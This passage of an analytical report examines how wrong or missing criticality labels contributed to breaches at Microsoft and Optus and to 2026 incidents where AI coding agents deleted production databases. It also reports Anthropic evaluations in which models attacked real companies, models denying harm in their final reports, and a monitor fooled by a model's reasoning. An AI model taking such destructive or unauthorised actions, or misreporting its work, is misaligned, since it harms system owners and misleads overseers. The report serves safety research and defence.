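Microsoft's account is also less reliable than an outside investigator's would be, because the company is describing its own breach. Microsoft first said it had no evidence that the intruders had accessed source code. Two months later, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which did not investigate this attack, noted that they had reached source code and internal systems as well as email. In the signing-key case, Microsoft published a probable explanation of the theft in September 2023, realised soon afterwards that part of it was wrong, and did not correct it until March 2024.

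Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company had since removed 6.3 million tenants and was tracking 97% of its production infrastructure centrally. The 97% figure covers only production assets, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft tracks accounts like the one in this breach, which was labelled non-production.

### Optus's dormant interface

Between 17 and 20 September 2022, an attacker took the personal details of about 9.5 million customers of Optus, an Australian telecoms company. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the industry's regulator, later sued Optus. ACMA's account is the weakest evidence of the six because, as ACMA says, it consists of allegations for a court to judge. Deloitte, a consultancy, studied the breach for Optus in 2022, but Optus kept the report confidential and argued in court that it was legally protected, according to Light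 Reading's *Optus domain unsecured for four years led to data breach*.

ACMA says the attacker used an interface through which programs could request customer data. Optus had put access controls on it, but a 2018 coding error made it possible to bypass them. The interface was on a little-used part of the company's website, which became reachable from the internet in 2020. In August 2021, Optus noticed the same error on its main site but did not detect or fix it on the little-used part, according to techpartner.news' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*.

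TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures* lists three occasions when ACMA believes Optus could have found the problem: when it reviewed and released the code in 2018, when it connected the interface to the internet in 2020, and when it found the error on the main site. A change like the second should prompt a review of a system's criticality label, because far more people could now reach the code and data, even though neither had changed.

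ACMA mainly blames the coding error, which Mi3's *Optus failed to protect customers, ACMA court documents reveal* also emphasises. It gives less weight to the misjudgement, alleging that Optus left the site in place for two years "despite the lack of any need for it". If ACMA is right, a complete list of the places that used the faulty access check would have given Optus about 13 months to fix this one before the attack. Labelling the site "dormant" would have been accurate but might have made things worse, because people tend to postpone work on unused systems.

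Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, has brought a separate case. In *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus*, it recommends giving every internet-facing domain a clear owner. An owner would have had a reason to ask why the interface still existed.

Optus could have prevented the breach by deleting a system that really was unused. The agent in the ordering database example makes the opposite mistake and destroys a system that only looks unused. A control that makes every deletion slow and difficult protects against destroying systems still in use, but it encourages companies to keep unused ones. Switching a system off for a few weeks before deleting it deals with both problems, because an attacker can't reach it in the meantime and any real users will complain.

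### What the cases can't show

None of these accounts describes a criticality label set too low. At Equifax, and by ACMA's account at Optus, staff lacked a fact about what a system contained or how it worked. In the two Microsoft breaches, "consumer" and "test" were accurate, but software or people made wrong inferences from them. The cases are good evidence that staff misjudge systems, with serious results, but they don't show how much harm wrong criticality levels cause. An audit found the best-documented wrong level so far, the "low" rating of the veterans' complaints system.

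The number of cases means little too, because they are here precisely because somebody misjudged a system. Even a complete collection of breaches would not show how much misjudgement adds to the risk. For that, one also needs to know how common it is among systems that came to no harm. Let b be the share of breached systems that staff had misjudged, and m the share of all systems that they have misjudged. If breaches are rare, a misjudged system is more likely to suffer one than a correctly judged system by a factor of

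[b/(1 − b)] ÷ [m/(1 − m)].

Suppose investigators found misjudgement in half of all breaches. If a tenth of all systems are misjudged, a misjudged system is nine times as likely to be breached as a correctly judged one, but if half are misjudged, the two are equally likely to be breached. Nobody has published the share of systems that are misjudged at any of these organisations.

Official statistics don't supply b either. US federal agencies reported 32,211 security incidents in fiscal year 2023 and classed 11 as major, including the Marshals Service attack and the second leak of tax forms. OMB sorts incidents by method into nine categories, such as phishing, lost equipment and attacks through websites. None of them is for a wrong or missing record, so an attack through a forgotten web server would count as a web attack. In 18% of the incidents, the method was unknown or fitted no category.

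Microsoft's clean-up gives a rare idea of how many neglected systems do not make the news. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company has decommissioned 1.4 million unused apps, besides the tenants. Midnight Blizzard is known to have got in through one old test tenant. One known breach among several million systems does not give a reliable failure rate for misjudged systems, because "unused" does not mean "misjudged", most of the tenants may have had no access to anything important, and attackers may have used others without anyone noticing.

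Most of these breaches also involved several faults at once, which Microsoft says is usual for the most serious security failures. The email theft of 2023 required a stolen key, a missed retirement date and software that confused two kinds of key. Correcting any one of these would have stopped the theft, so three experts could each name a different root cause and all be right. It is more useful for an organisation to ask which fault would have been cheapest to correct beforehand than to divide the blame into percentages. At Optus, for example, the cheapest correction was probably switching off the unused site rather than improving the company's records.

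Investigators also know that a breach occurred, which affects what they look for and makes a gap in the inventory look like a cause. Many companies probably have similar gaps and no breach, but Senate subcommittees don't review their old audits.

The biggest difference between these breaches and mistakes by AI agents is that attackers search for neglected systems. An agent that is only trying to finish its task uses the systems the task leads it to, so it should come across a forgotten test account less often than a skilled intruder would. These breaches may therefore overstate the danger from an agent's honest mistakes, though not from an agent that an attacker controls. They also provide little evidence about accidental deletion, since thieves usually copy data and leave the original in place.

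An organisation with enough incidents of its own could measure the effect of wrong labels directly, using a method that medical researchers use for rare diseases. For each system involved in an incident, it would randomly pick several that were not. Someone who doesn't know which systems were involved would then compare each system's label from before the incident with the facts at that time. The labels have to come from a copy of the inventory made before the incident, because staff often correct a record as soon as something goes wrong.

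## Incidents with AI agents and experiments that rebuild them

That method needs a copy of the inventory from before each incident, and the public accounts of accidents with AI agents don't include one. These accounts often show what an agent believed a system was and where that belief came from. In each of the four incidents below, an agent damaged or broke into real systems during a step that was supposed to affect only duplicates, a staging system, a disposable database or a simulation. A recorded label was clearly wrong only in the last incident.

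### Four incidents in 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, he describes losing its course platform. On 26 February, he was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform treated his existing systems as if they did not exist and started creating new ones. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those.

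Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the state file from the old computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude replaced the current state file with the old one. It then reasoned that Terraform had created the duplicates, so Terraform should remove them, and ran a command that destroys everything listed in the state file, which now included the platform's production systems. The command deleted them all, including a database with two and a half years of coursework and its automatic backups. Amazon restored the data 24 hours later from a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account.

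The state file is a kind of asset inventory. At first the production systems were unlisted. By the time of the deletion the file listed them correctly, but Claude apparently guessed that it was a list of duplicates. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake only produced the duplicates, and the production systems were not in danger until the correct file was restored.

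A better label might not have helped, because no control was in place to check it. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* lists, as one of the causes, a mode that skips permission requests. Grigorev had also put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its production database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the hosting company, Railway, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by PocketOS's founder, Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment. According to a summary on bubbles.town, the agent ran into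 a credential mismatch, decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was created for managing web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete production volumes.

The task was correctly labeled "staging", but the label did not limit what the token could reach. The agent seems to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is uncertain because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation, as The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warns. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blames the surrounding systems more than the model. If a control had relaxed its checks because the agent was working in staging, it would have let the deletion through even though the label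 was correct.

In the third incident, the agent supplied the false label itself. On 28 July, Claude Opus 5 erased the live database of a developer's personal website, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. The developer had let the agent run commands on it and repair its structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that worked out planned changes by replaying all earlier ones in a disposable "shadow" database. Prisma usually created the shadow database automatically, but many hosting companies don't allow this, so users had to supply an address. Claude supplied the address of the live database, which labelled that database as disposable.

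Prisma cleared the database, as it does with any shadow database, and started rebuilding it from an outdated set of changes. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the old changes did not include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The fullest account of the incident is a Russian trade-press report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026).

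The shadow-database setting works like an environment label, since Prisma treats whatever database it points to as disposable. No existing record seems to have been wrong. An inventory entry marking the database as production could have helped a control, but only if the control also detected that the command would erase it. The command's name, "migrate diff", suggests a harmless comparison.

The fourth case comes from Anthropic's own security tests. The tests gave Claude models a fictional company to break into and a hidden piece of information to find. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. With a further case that Anthropic found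 in August, four models attacked real systems in seven test runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
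- An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, looked for another and broke into a real company's systems. It stopped after recognising the company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The environment label in the prompts was wrong from the start, not stale. Testing every route to the internet beforehand would have revealed the error. The prompts also lacked a second label listing the systems that the model was allowed to attack. That omission matters most for Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise.

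In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, whose belief in the prompt was arguably reasonable. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted good evidence that the systems were real.

### How often agents act on the wrong target

Four well-known cases can't show how common such mistakes are. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), also known as ROGUE-AI, used AI agents to collect 253 reported incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. The agents compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed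 the deletion to human error.

Wang and colleagues kept 199 verified incidents in which an agent's own decision led to the outcome. A wrong target was the main cause of 25 of these (13%). It was also the most common cause among the 72 incidents that did real-world harm, accounting for 23 of them (32%). In the full set, the most common cause was an agent following text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Most of those cases were demonstrations by researchers, and only two of the 72 harmful incidents involved such an attack.

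The "wrong target" category covers wrong paths, recipients, accounts, amounts and units as well as wrong environments. One agent sent about $441,000 in cryptocurrency because it confused two units, a mistake that no criticality label would have prevented. The category can also hide label errors, because Wang and colleagues recorded the cause closest to the agent's decision. If an agent chose the wrong database because of a stale tag, the catalogue would list the wrong target but not the stale tag. Some label errors may also be in other categories, such as the 21 harmful incidents in which an agent took a drastic step without a check that a person would normally have faced.

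The categories are also somewhat uncertain. Another model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the original answers and chose the same cause for 55 of them. Wrong targets therefore account for roughly a third of the harmful incidents (23 of 72), but this figure doesn't measure the share of incidents that wrong labels caused.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled a second catalogue, with 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. It includes 92 safety failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Some of these involved self-driving vehicles or other systems without a language model, so the closest comparison with ROGUE-AI is the group in which a generative AI system acted:

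| | Incidents with real harm | Of these, without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| ROGUE-AI | 72 | 62 (86%) |
| Agent Incident Registry, generative systems that acted | 81 | 34 (42%) |

The two catalogues differ on whether honest mistakes or attacks do most of the harm, probably in large part because they select and group incidents differently. ROGUE-AI leaves out agents whose owners used them maliciously and counts reported attack campaigns in a separate group. The registry also goes back further. The distinction between mistakes and attacks matters for labels because a correct "production" tag may stop an agent that is trying to help, but may also help an attacker who wants the agent to find production.

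Neither catalogue can give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without incident. None of the fields that Kumar and colleagues describe records whether a label was wrong, and 390 of the 487 records have no information on how the controls performed. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in what the registry includes. Still, both catalogues contain many accidents without an attacker, and some tests of agents leave such accidents out. All 1,054 cases in one benchmark that Kumar and colleagues examined involved an attack.

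### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

A report can give the wrong cause, especially if it relies on the agent's explanation. ROGUE-AI therefore rebuilds incidents and tests whether the harm still happens once the reported cause is removed. Its main example is from July 2025. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to Wang and colleagues, the report attributed the deletion to a database shared between the agent's development work and the live site.

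They turned this explanation into an experiment in five steps:

1. An AI agent breaks the report down into a task, a hazard, a harmful action and the resulting harm. For Replit, the task is to repair a search function, the hazard is the shared database, the action is running the software's tests, and the harm is the loss of live records.
2. Another agent builds the situation offline with invented data. The tests recreate a table in the live database, so running them wipes 1,206 records. A documentation file states correctly that the test and production systems share a database.
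3. The builder also makes a matched control, a copy without the hazard. Here, the tests use a temporary database.
4. A model from a different company reviews the build. Ordinary code then runs a deliberately reckless script, which must cause the harm in the incident version and must not cause it in the control.
5. The models under test work on both versions several times. Code inspects the database afterwards and ignores what the model reports about its own work.

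The last rule matters because models often misreported the outcome. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

For each model, the effect of the hazard is

share of incident sessions with harm − share of control sessions with harm.

If the incident and control versions differ only in the hazard, the difference in harm between them measures the hazard's effect. In the Replit case, the models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the reported explanation. The rate varied widely between models, and GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in six initial sessions or in 60 repeats. In two commercial coding tools, Codex CLI and Claude Code, the models asked for permission because of the code freeze and did no harm in six sessions.

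The label was correct in this rebuilt case. An agent that read the documentation file could learn that the tests would touch production, but it also had to connect that fact to the command it was about to run. The experiment shows that agents can miss a correct statement about an environment, but it doesn't measure what happens when the statement is false.

### How often current models repeat the mistakes

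Wang and colleagues built 108 such cases from 96 incidents and ran five models on them, normally three times in each condition. Each figure below is the share of sessions with harm when the hazard was present:

| Model | All 108 cases | Wrong target (10 cases) | High-impact step without a check (19 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 17% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 18% | 29% |
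| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 21% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 21% | 43% |

Harm occurred in at most 1% of control sessions overall and in none of the wrong-target control sessions, so the hazards caused nearly all of the harm. Seven cases had no control that differed only in the hazard, so part of the difference in harm in those cases may come from the control.

The wrong-target rates come from only about 30 sessions per model, too few to rank the models. Across the whole study, differences between cases explain 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models only 2%. The table would look much the same if every model chose the wrong system every time in two of the ten wrong-target cases and never in the other eight. Every incident session also contains a known hazard, unlike most ordinary work. For both reasons, the rates don't mean that each agent has a one-in-five chance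 of choosing the wrong system.

The study's headline figure is that it reproduced the reported harm in 89% of cases, but the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 cases, or 53%. Wang and colleagues reached 89% by trying older or weaker models on the rest, and by giving agents more time or adding missing details from the reports. Current models may therefore no longer make some of these mistakes.

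The DataTalks.Club incident has been hard to rebuild. In a version with an old Terraform state file, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm in 12 sessions, half of them in commercial coding tools. That result is still compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 24%. The rebuilt case may also lack something important from the original session, such as the long clean-up before the destructive command. Wang and colleagues give missing context as the main reason some destructive cases never reproduced.

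The commercial tools were not much safer than the study's own simple agent program. Across ten destructive cases, including Replit and the Terraform deletion, each tool caused harm in three of 30 sessions. All six harmful sessions came from one case, in which the agent had to reorganise files that a Mac had moved to iCloud. The agent copied the empty placeholders left on the computer, confirmed that the copies matched and deleted the originals. The user had asked for this check, but it missed the problem because a copy of an empty file matches the original.

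Newer models may cause harm less often. On 63 of the cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. The comparison leaves out 30 cases in which a safety filter returned empty replies.

Rebuilding the incidents also adds uncertainty. When GPT-5.6-sol independently rebuilt 11 incidents from the same records, the overall harm rate was similar (11 of 30 sessions compared with 11 of 33), but the two versions agreed on whether the harm recurred in only six of the 11 incidents. The averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any one incident.

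### Warnings that name the hazard

Wang and colleagues then tested what stops an agent from causing harm. For each model, they took the 7 to 11 cases in which it had caused harm at least twice in three sessions, and changed one thing at a time. The notes in the table appeared after every tool output.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A note of the same length that does not mention the hazard | 83–98% |
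| The user repeats the rule that the agent should follow | 67–80% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| A safe way to do the task exists, but the task does not mention it | 67–100% |
| The task names the safe way | 17–60% |

The rates start high because Wang and colleagues chose cases that the models usually failed, so they can't be compared with the 18% to 33% above, but the rows can still be compared with each other. The neutral note added text but had little effect, so the content of the warning mattered. The tests with a repeated rule or a safe alternative covered only cases where such a rule or alternative existed.

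A label is most like the note that states only the hazard. An agent that sees "production" on a database must still work out that its next command will erase the data. In the Replit case, the stronger warning stated that the tests would drop the production database. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding the consequence cut harm from 58% to about 2%. An organisation that shows labels to its agents could therefore benefit more from a sentence about what the command would do than from a one-word tag.

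But whoever writes the warning has to know about the hazard. If an inventory lists the ordering database as "test", software that writes warnings from the inventory will produce none, or will reassure the agent. The experiment shows how to get agents to act on correct information, but a company with stale labels has to correct them first.

Warnings do not always help, either. Wang and colleagues stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the harmful step, then had the same model choose its next step again five times, with and without single changes. In 78 sessions (38%), at least one warning about the hazard reduced the chance of harm by at least half, while a neutral note did not. In 42 sessions (20%), the latest tool output showed the hazard, and the model nearly always took the harmful step anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of those 42 sessions.

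Models also rarely mentioned a hazard unprompted. In 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's own text never named the hazard before the harm, although a tool output had already revealed it in 64 of them. A reviewer checking the agent's stated reasons for signs of doubt would have found none.

### Changing the label itself

In ROGUE-AI, the control removes the danger. To measure the effect of a wrong label, researchers would have to keep the danger the same and change only what the agent reads about it. The Replit case could easily provide such a test:

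| What the documentation states | Tests use the live database | Tests use a temporary database |
|---|---|---|
| They use the live database | Correct warning | Over-label |
| Nothing | Missing label | Missing label |
| They use a temporary database | Under-label | Correct reassurance |

The top left cell is the existing incident condition. Comparing the three cells in the middle column would show how much harm a false label adds compared with no label. If the harm rates were 40% and 20%, about 80 sessions per cell would usually be enough to detect the difference. This would be affordable, since running one model through all of ROGUE-AI's cases costs between $0.54 and $47.

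The closest existing experiments are the ones Anthropic ran on its own incidents. Researchers returned to a chosen moment in the original record, edited what the model had just read or written, and let it continue. The table gives the results for two of the models:

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | Stated that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
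| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host is on the public internet | Never uploaded the malicious program by the original route, though 22% of continuations looked for a simulated way to do it |
| Internal research model | None | Backed off in 5.5% of continuations |
| Internal research model | A neutral sentence at the start of its reasoning | Backed off in 14% |
| Internal research model | A sentence at the start of its reasoning that the internet is simulated | Backed off in 0% |
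| Internal research model | A sentence at the start of its reasoning that the target is real | Backed off in 100% |

The last three rows come closest to a test of true and false labels. The share of continuations in which the model backed off was 14 percentage points lower with the false sentence than with the neutral one, and 86 points higher with the true one. The false sentence could do little damage because the model had already spent hundreds of steps acting as if its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic also inserted these sentences into the model's reasoning, where they probably influence the model more than a tag in an inventory would.

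All of these continuations started from a session in which the prompt had already said there was no internet access, so they show how hard it is to undo a false label, but not what would have happened with a correct one. Anthropic suggested in July that telling the models they had internet access might have changed their behaviour. Testing that would require new sessions that start with such a prompt.

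Mythos 5 could recognise real systems when it saw the evidence without the rest of the session. Fresh copies of the model judged 79% of the individual tool outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model clearly did so for about 1%. The false label was one reason for this gap, but the model's own earlier steps also seem to have contributed. When researchers inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. A correct label that an agent reads at the start of a long task may likewise lose much of its effect before the agent reaches a dangerous command.

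A false label can also pass from an agent to its reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after a session. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. This is a real example of two checks relying on the same wrong label. In the simple model, sharing a wrong label makes the second check much less useful.

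Auto mode's classifier, which does not receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. This is some support for withholding the explanations, but the classifier also differs from the monitors in other ways. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the company now tests for it before releasing a model. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

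In these incidents, unlike in ordinary office work, Anthropic had instructed the models to attack something, so believing they were in a simulation made an attack seem acceptable. An agent clearing out unused databases has no such instruction, but it could make a similar mistake because a "test" tag makes a deletion seem acceptable.

### Agents that supply their own false premises

Agents can be wrong about their surroundings even without a wrong label. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 attempts at command-line tasks by seven models in three agent programs. Another model drafted an analysis of each of the 1,184 failures, and two people then identified the decisive error. In the largest group, 30.7% of failures, that error was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or the environment. That is about 363 failures,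 or a fifth of all attempts.

In one example, an agent's command to move into a project folder failed without an error message, and the agent spent the next 20 steps building a website in the wrong place. In another, an agent found that a program for running commands as administrator was missing and concluded that it lacked permission to do the task. Each agent could have tested its assumption with a single command.

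These were benchmark tasks, and failing one usually meant incomplete work, not a deleted database. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, also date from 2025. The 30.7% therefore doesn't show how often today's agents mistake production for test. It does suggest that guesses like those at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS belong to a common type of error, which better labels would only partly address because a correct tag doesn't help an agent that never looks it up.

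Looking up a tag can make things worse if the tag is wrong. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents check critical assumptions about their environment before relying on them. An agent that does this by reading a stale "test" tag will become more confident in a false belief. To avoid this, it would have to check something that changes as the system is used, such as the date of the latest order.

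A reviewer has little time to step in after an error. Half of the decisive errors occurred by the seventh step, and the median agent then had one step left in which to recover. The first visible sign of trouble typically came about ten steps after the error. Zhao and colleagues also had a model monitor the sessions as they unfolded and flag those that were already past recovery. It flagged 15% of the failures from false premises when given only the task's name, and 32% when also given the task's main requirements.

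## Measures against wrong labels and the evidence for each

A reviewer rarely has time to stop an agent that has already made a mistake, so an organisation has to prepare for wrong labels. It can improve the labels or limit the damage when one is wrong. In the table, the first six measures improve labels and the last five limit damage. "Partly" means a measure helps in some cases.

| Measure | Unlisted asset | No label | Wrong from the start | Stale | Control ignores the label |
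|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic discovery | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Required fields | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Written reasons | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Expiry dates | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Monthly check | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Rules on who sets labels and how | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Unlabelled means critical | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
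| Live signs of use | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Random checks of low-labelled assets | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate production credentials | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Recoverable deletion | Deletions only | Deletions only | Deletions only | Deletions only | Deletions only |

Most of these measures come from ordinary IT management. The evidence for them is usually a recommendation or one organisation's experience, not a test with agents.

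### Finding unlisted assets

CISA's *BOD 23-01*, a directive from October 2022, gave US civilian agencies six months to start searching their networks for devices automatically every seven days. The search must cover at least every address an agency uses in IPv4, the older of the two internet address systems. A weekly search that works properly finds a new device, on average, three and a half days after it connects.

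Asset discovery finds a device's address, but someone still has to decide how important the device is. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Improving Asset Visibility and Vulnerability Detection on Federal Networks* explains that the directive covers only basic discovery and scanning for known weaknesses. It excludes containers, the short-lived packages in which much modern software runs, and online software managed by an outside company. An agent could create and delete a container between two searches. CISA also warns that staff wrongly consider many networks "air-gapped", or physically cut off from other networks. If staff skip a network for that reason, one wrong label leaves a whole group of assets unlisted.

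The next measure is to link each device to its system. Commerce OIG's *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management* (2024) tested this link at the US Commerce Department, which had required it since December 2022. By April 2024, only 69 of 303 systems (23%) had any devices linked to them in the department's monitoring data. The most important systems were linked less often than the rest, at 5 of 32 high-impact systems and 4 of 40 high-value assets. A control on an agent might find no category for an unlinked device, as with VA's unlinked servers.

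A newer directive, which CISA (2026) announced in June, relies on labels directly. How quickly an agency must fix a flaw depends partly on whether the device is exposed to the public internet, and agencies must tag exposed devices and confirm their exposed addresses every quarter. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, so a server that wrongly lacks the tag could wait weeks longer for a repair. CISA's own scans can catch that mistake because anyone can test from outside whether a server answers, but no similar test can show whether a company could keep operating without the server.

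It is too early for results because agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic".

### Required fields and written reasons

New York requires the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses to keep a complete and accurate asset inventory. Under Section 500.13 of its cybersecurity rules, *Asset management and data retention requirements*, firms must track, where applicable, each asset's owner, location, classification or sensitivity, end-of-support date, and recovery time objective (how soon the firm needs it working again after a failure). The requirement took effect on 1 November 2025, according to ComplianceForge, a compliance vendor. Firms must also decide how often to update and validate the inventory, but the text quoted in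 eol.network's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 §500.13* sets no minimum frequency.

The recovery time is useful as a second indication of how critical an asset is. If the ordering database had a "test" tag and a recovery time of one hour, at least one of the two would be wrong, and simple software could flag the contradiction. This check only works if someone updates one of the fields when the asset changes. If the same engineer fills in both on the first day and nobody updates them, they will still agree after both have become stale.

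Required fields mainly fix blanks, and the effect of New York's rule on accuracy is untested.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that staff also write down why a system received a special category, and the department agreed. This measure is untested too, but it could have given the department's auditors, and the team that took over the veterans' complaints system, the reasons they asked for, which nobody had recorded. At ten minutes per system, one person could write reasons for all 980 of the department's systems in about four weeks.

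Writing "low impact" as the reason for a low rating wastes time. A useful reason is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "low, because no paying customer uses this database". Anyone can check that statement a year later, and software may be able to check it every day. The fixed criteria for the power grid have the same advantage.

### Expiry dates and regular checks

An expiry date makes an old label count as missing until someone confirms it. If the control treats missing labels as critical, an asset with an expired high label stays in the strict tier, while one with an expired low label gets more checking. An organisation can therefore set low labels to expire sooner than high ones, which is the opposite of rechecking only the important systems. Spreading the dates over the year keeps the low labels from all expiring at once and filling the review queue. The case for expiry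 dates is based on the model of how labels age, not on a trial.

The US Marshals Service goes further and checks its records every month. Each system's security officer and owner meet, work through a list of 17 tasks, sign it and upload it. The tasks include verifying the inventory record and the system's category, description, and privacy and contingency plans. One security officer told the auditors that the list was useful for communicating with owners and monitoring changes. The auditors suggest it as a model for the whole department and call it effective "in our judgment", but they didn't compare records from before and after its introduction. They also found a Marshals system in the wrong category despite the check, so two people who know a system well can still overlook the same mistake every month.

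The earlier example of 1,000 systems, 50 of them critical at the start, illustrates how much frequent checks could achieve. The last column uses the model's invented catch rates.

| Time between checks | Checks per year | Critical systems with a low label, on average | Under-labelling rate | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 333 | 14 | 22% | 28% |
| One year | 1,000 | 4.7 | 9% | 17% |
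| One month | 12,000 | 0.4 | 1% | 11% |

Shortening the interval between checks from three years to one prevents far more missed actions per extra check than shortening it from one year to one month. If two people spent half an hour on each monthly check, the checks in the last row would take 12,000 working hours a year, or six to seven full-time employees. The table also assumes that every check finds every wrong label. Yearly checks are probably enough for most systems, but those whose use is changing quickly probably need monthly checks, whatever their current label.

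### Who may set a label

A recent label may still come from an unreliable source. *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019) is NIST's guidance on attributes, the facts that software uses to decide whether to allow a request. Its example scale gives low confidence to self-reported values, medium to values from an authenticated source, and high to values derived from the original source. An organisation could store this rating beside each label and relax a check only when the confidence is high. The engineer's own "test" tag would then not be enough to let an agent delete the ordering database.

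A requester must also be unable to change the requested object's attributes to influence the decision, so the account an agent works under should not have permission to edit tags. Hu and colleagues also call for a mechanism that assigns attributes to every new object, and for agreed dictionaries of values, which would prevent the mismatch between "production" and "Production".

Even a reliable source can supply a wrong value. Hu and colleagues give the example of a lender who is certain that a credit score came from the credit agency but still disagrees with the number. They also advise keeping a recent copy of the attributes in case the main source is unavailable. That copy can be out of date, so a control on agents should check its age and become stricter when it is old. Hu and colleagues offer considerations and examples, but they did not test whether following their guidance makes labels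 more accurate.

### Treating unlabelled assets as critical

A control that treats a missing label as critical covers both unlisted assets and unlabelled ones. It can also cover some labels it does not recognise, depending on how the rule is worded. For example, a rule that relaxes checks only when the tag is exactly "test" sends "Test", "tset" and an empty field to the strict tier. The rule would still relax checks on the ordering database, because its tag is exactly "test".

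The usual objection to strict defaults is that they overload reviewers, and the review-budget example shows that this can happen quickly. High-labelled actions already take up 875 of the 1,000 available reviews, so the queue overflows if more than 1.4% of the remaining 9,125 actions concern unlabelled assets. At 10%, the strict queue would hold about 1,790 actions, and staff could review only 56% of them.

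But one decision about an asset can settle many actions. If those 10% of actions all involved the same 30 databases, labelling those databases would clear them. Similarly, one new entry in the settings for Claude Code's auto mode can end a series of blocks. Anthropic advises companies to add their code repositories and main internal services first, which removes the most common false alarms, but it gives no figures for how many alarms this prevents. The high number of alarms may last longer in a company whose agents touch new assets every day.

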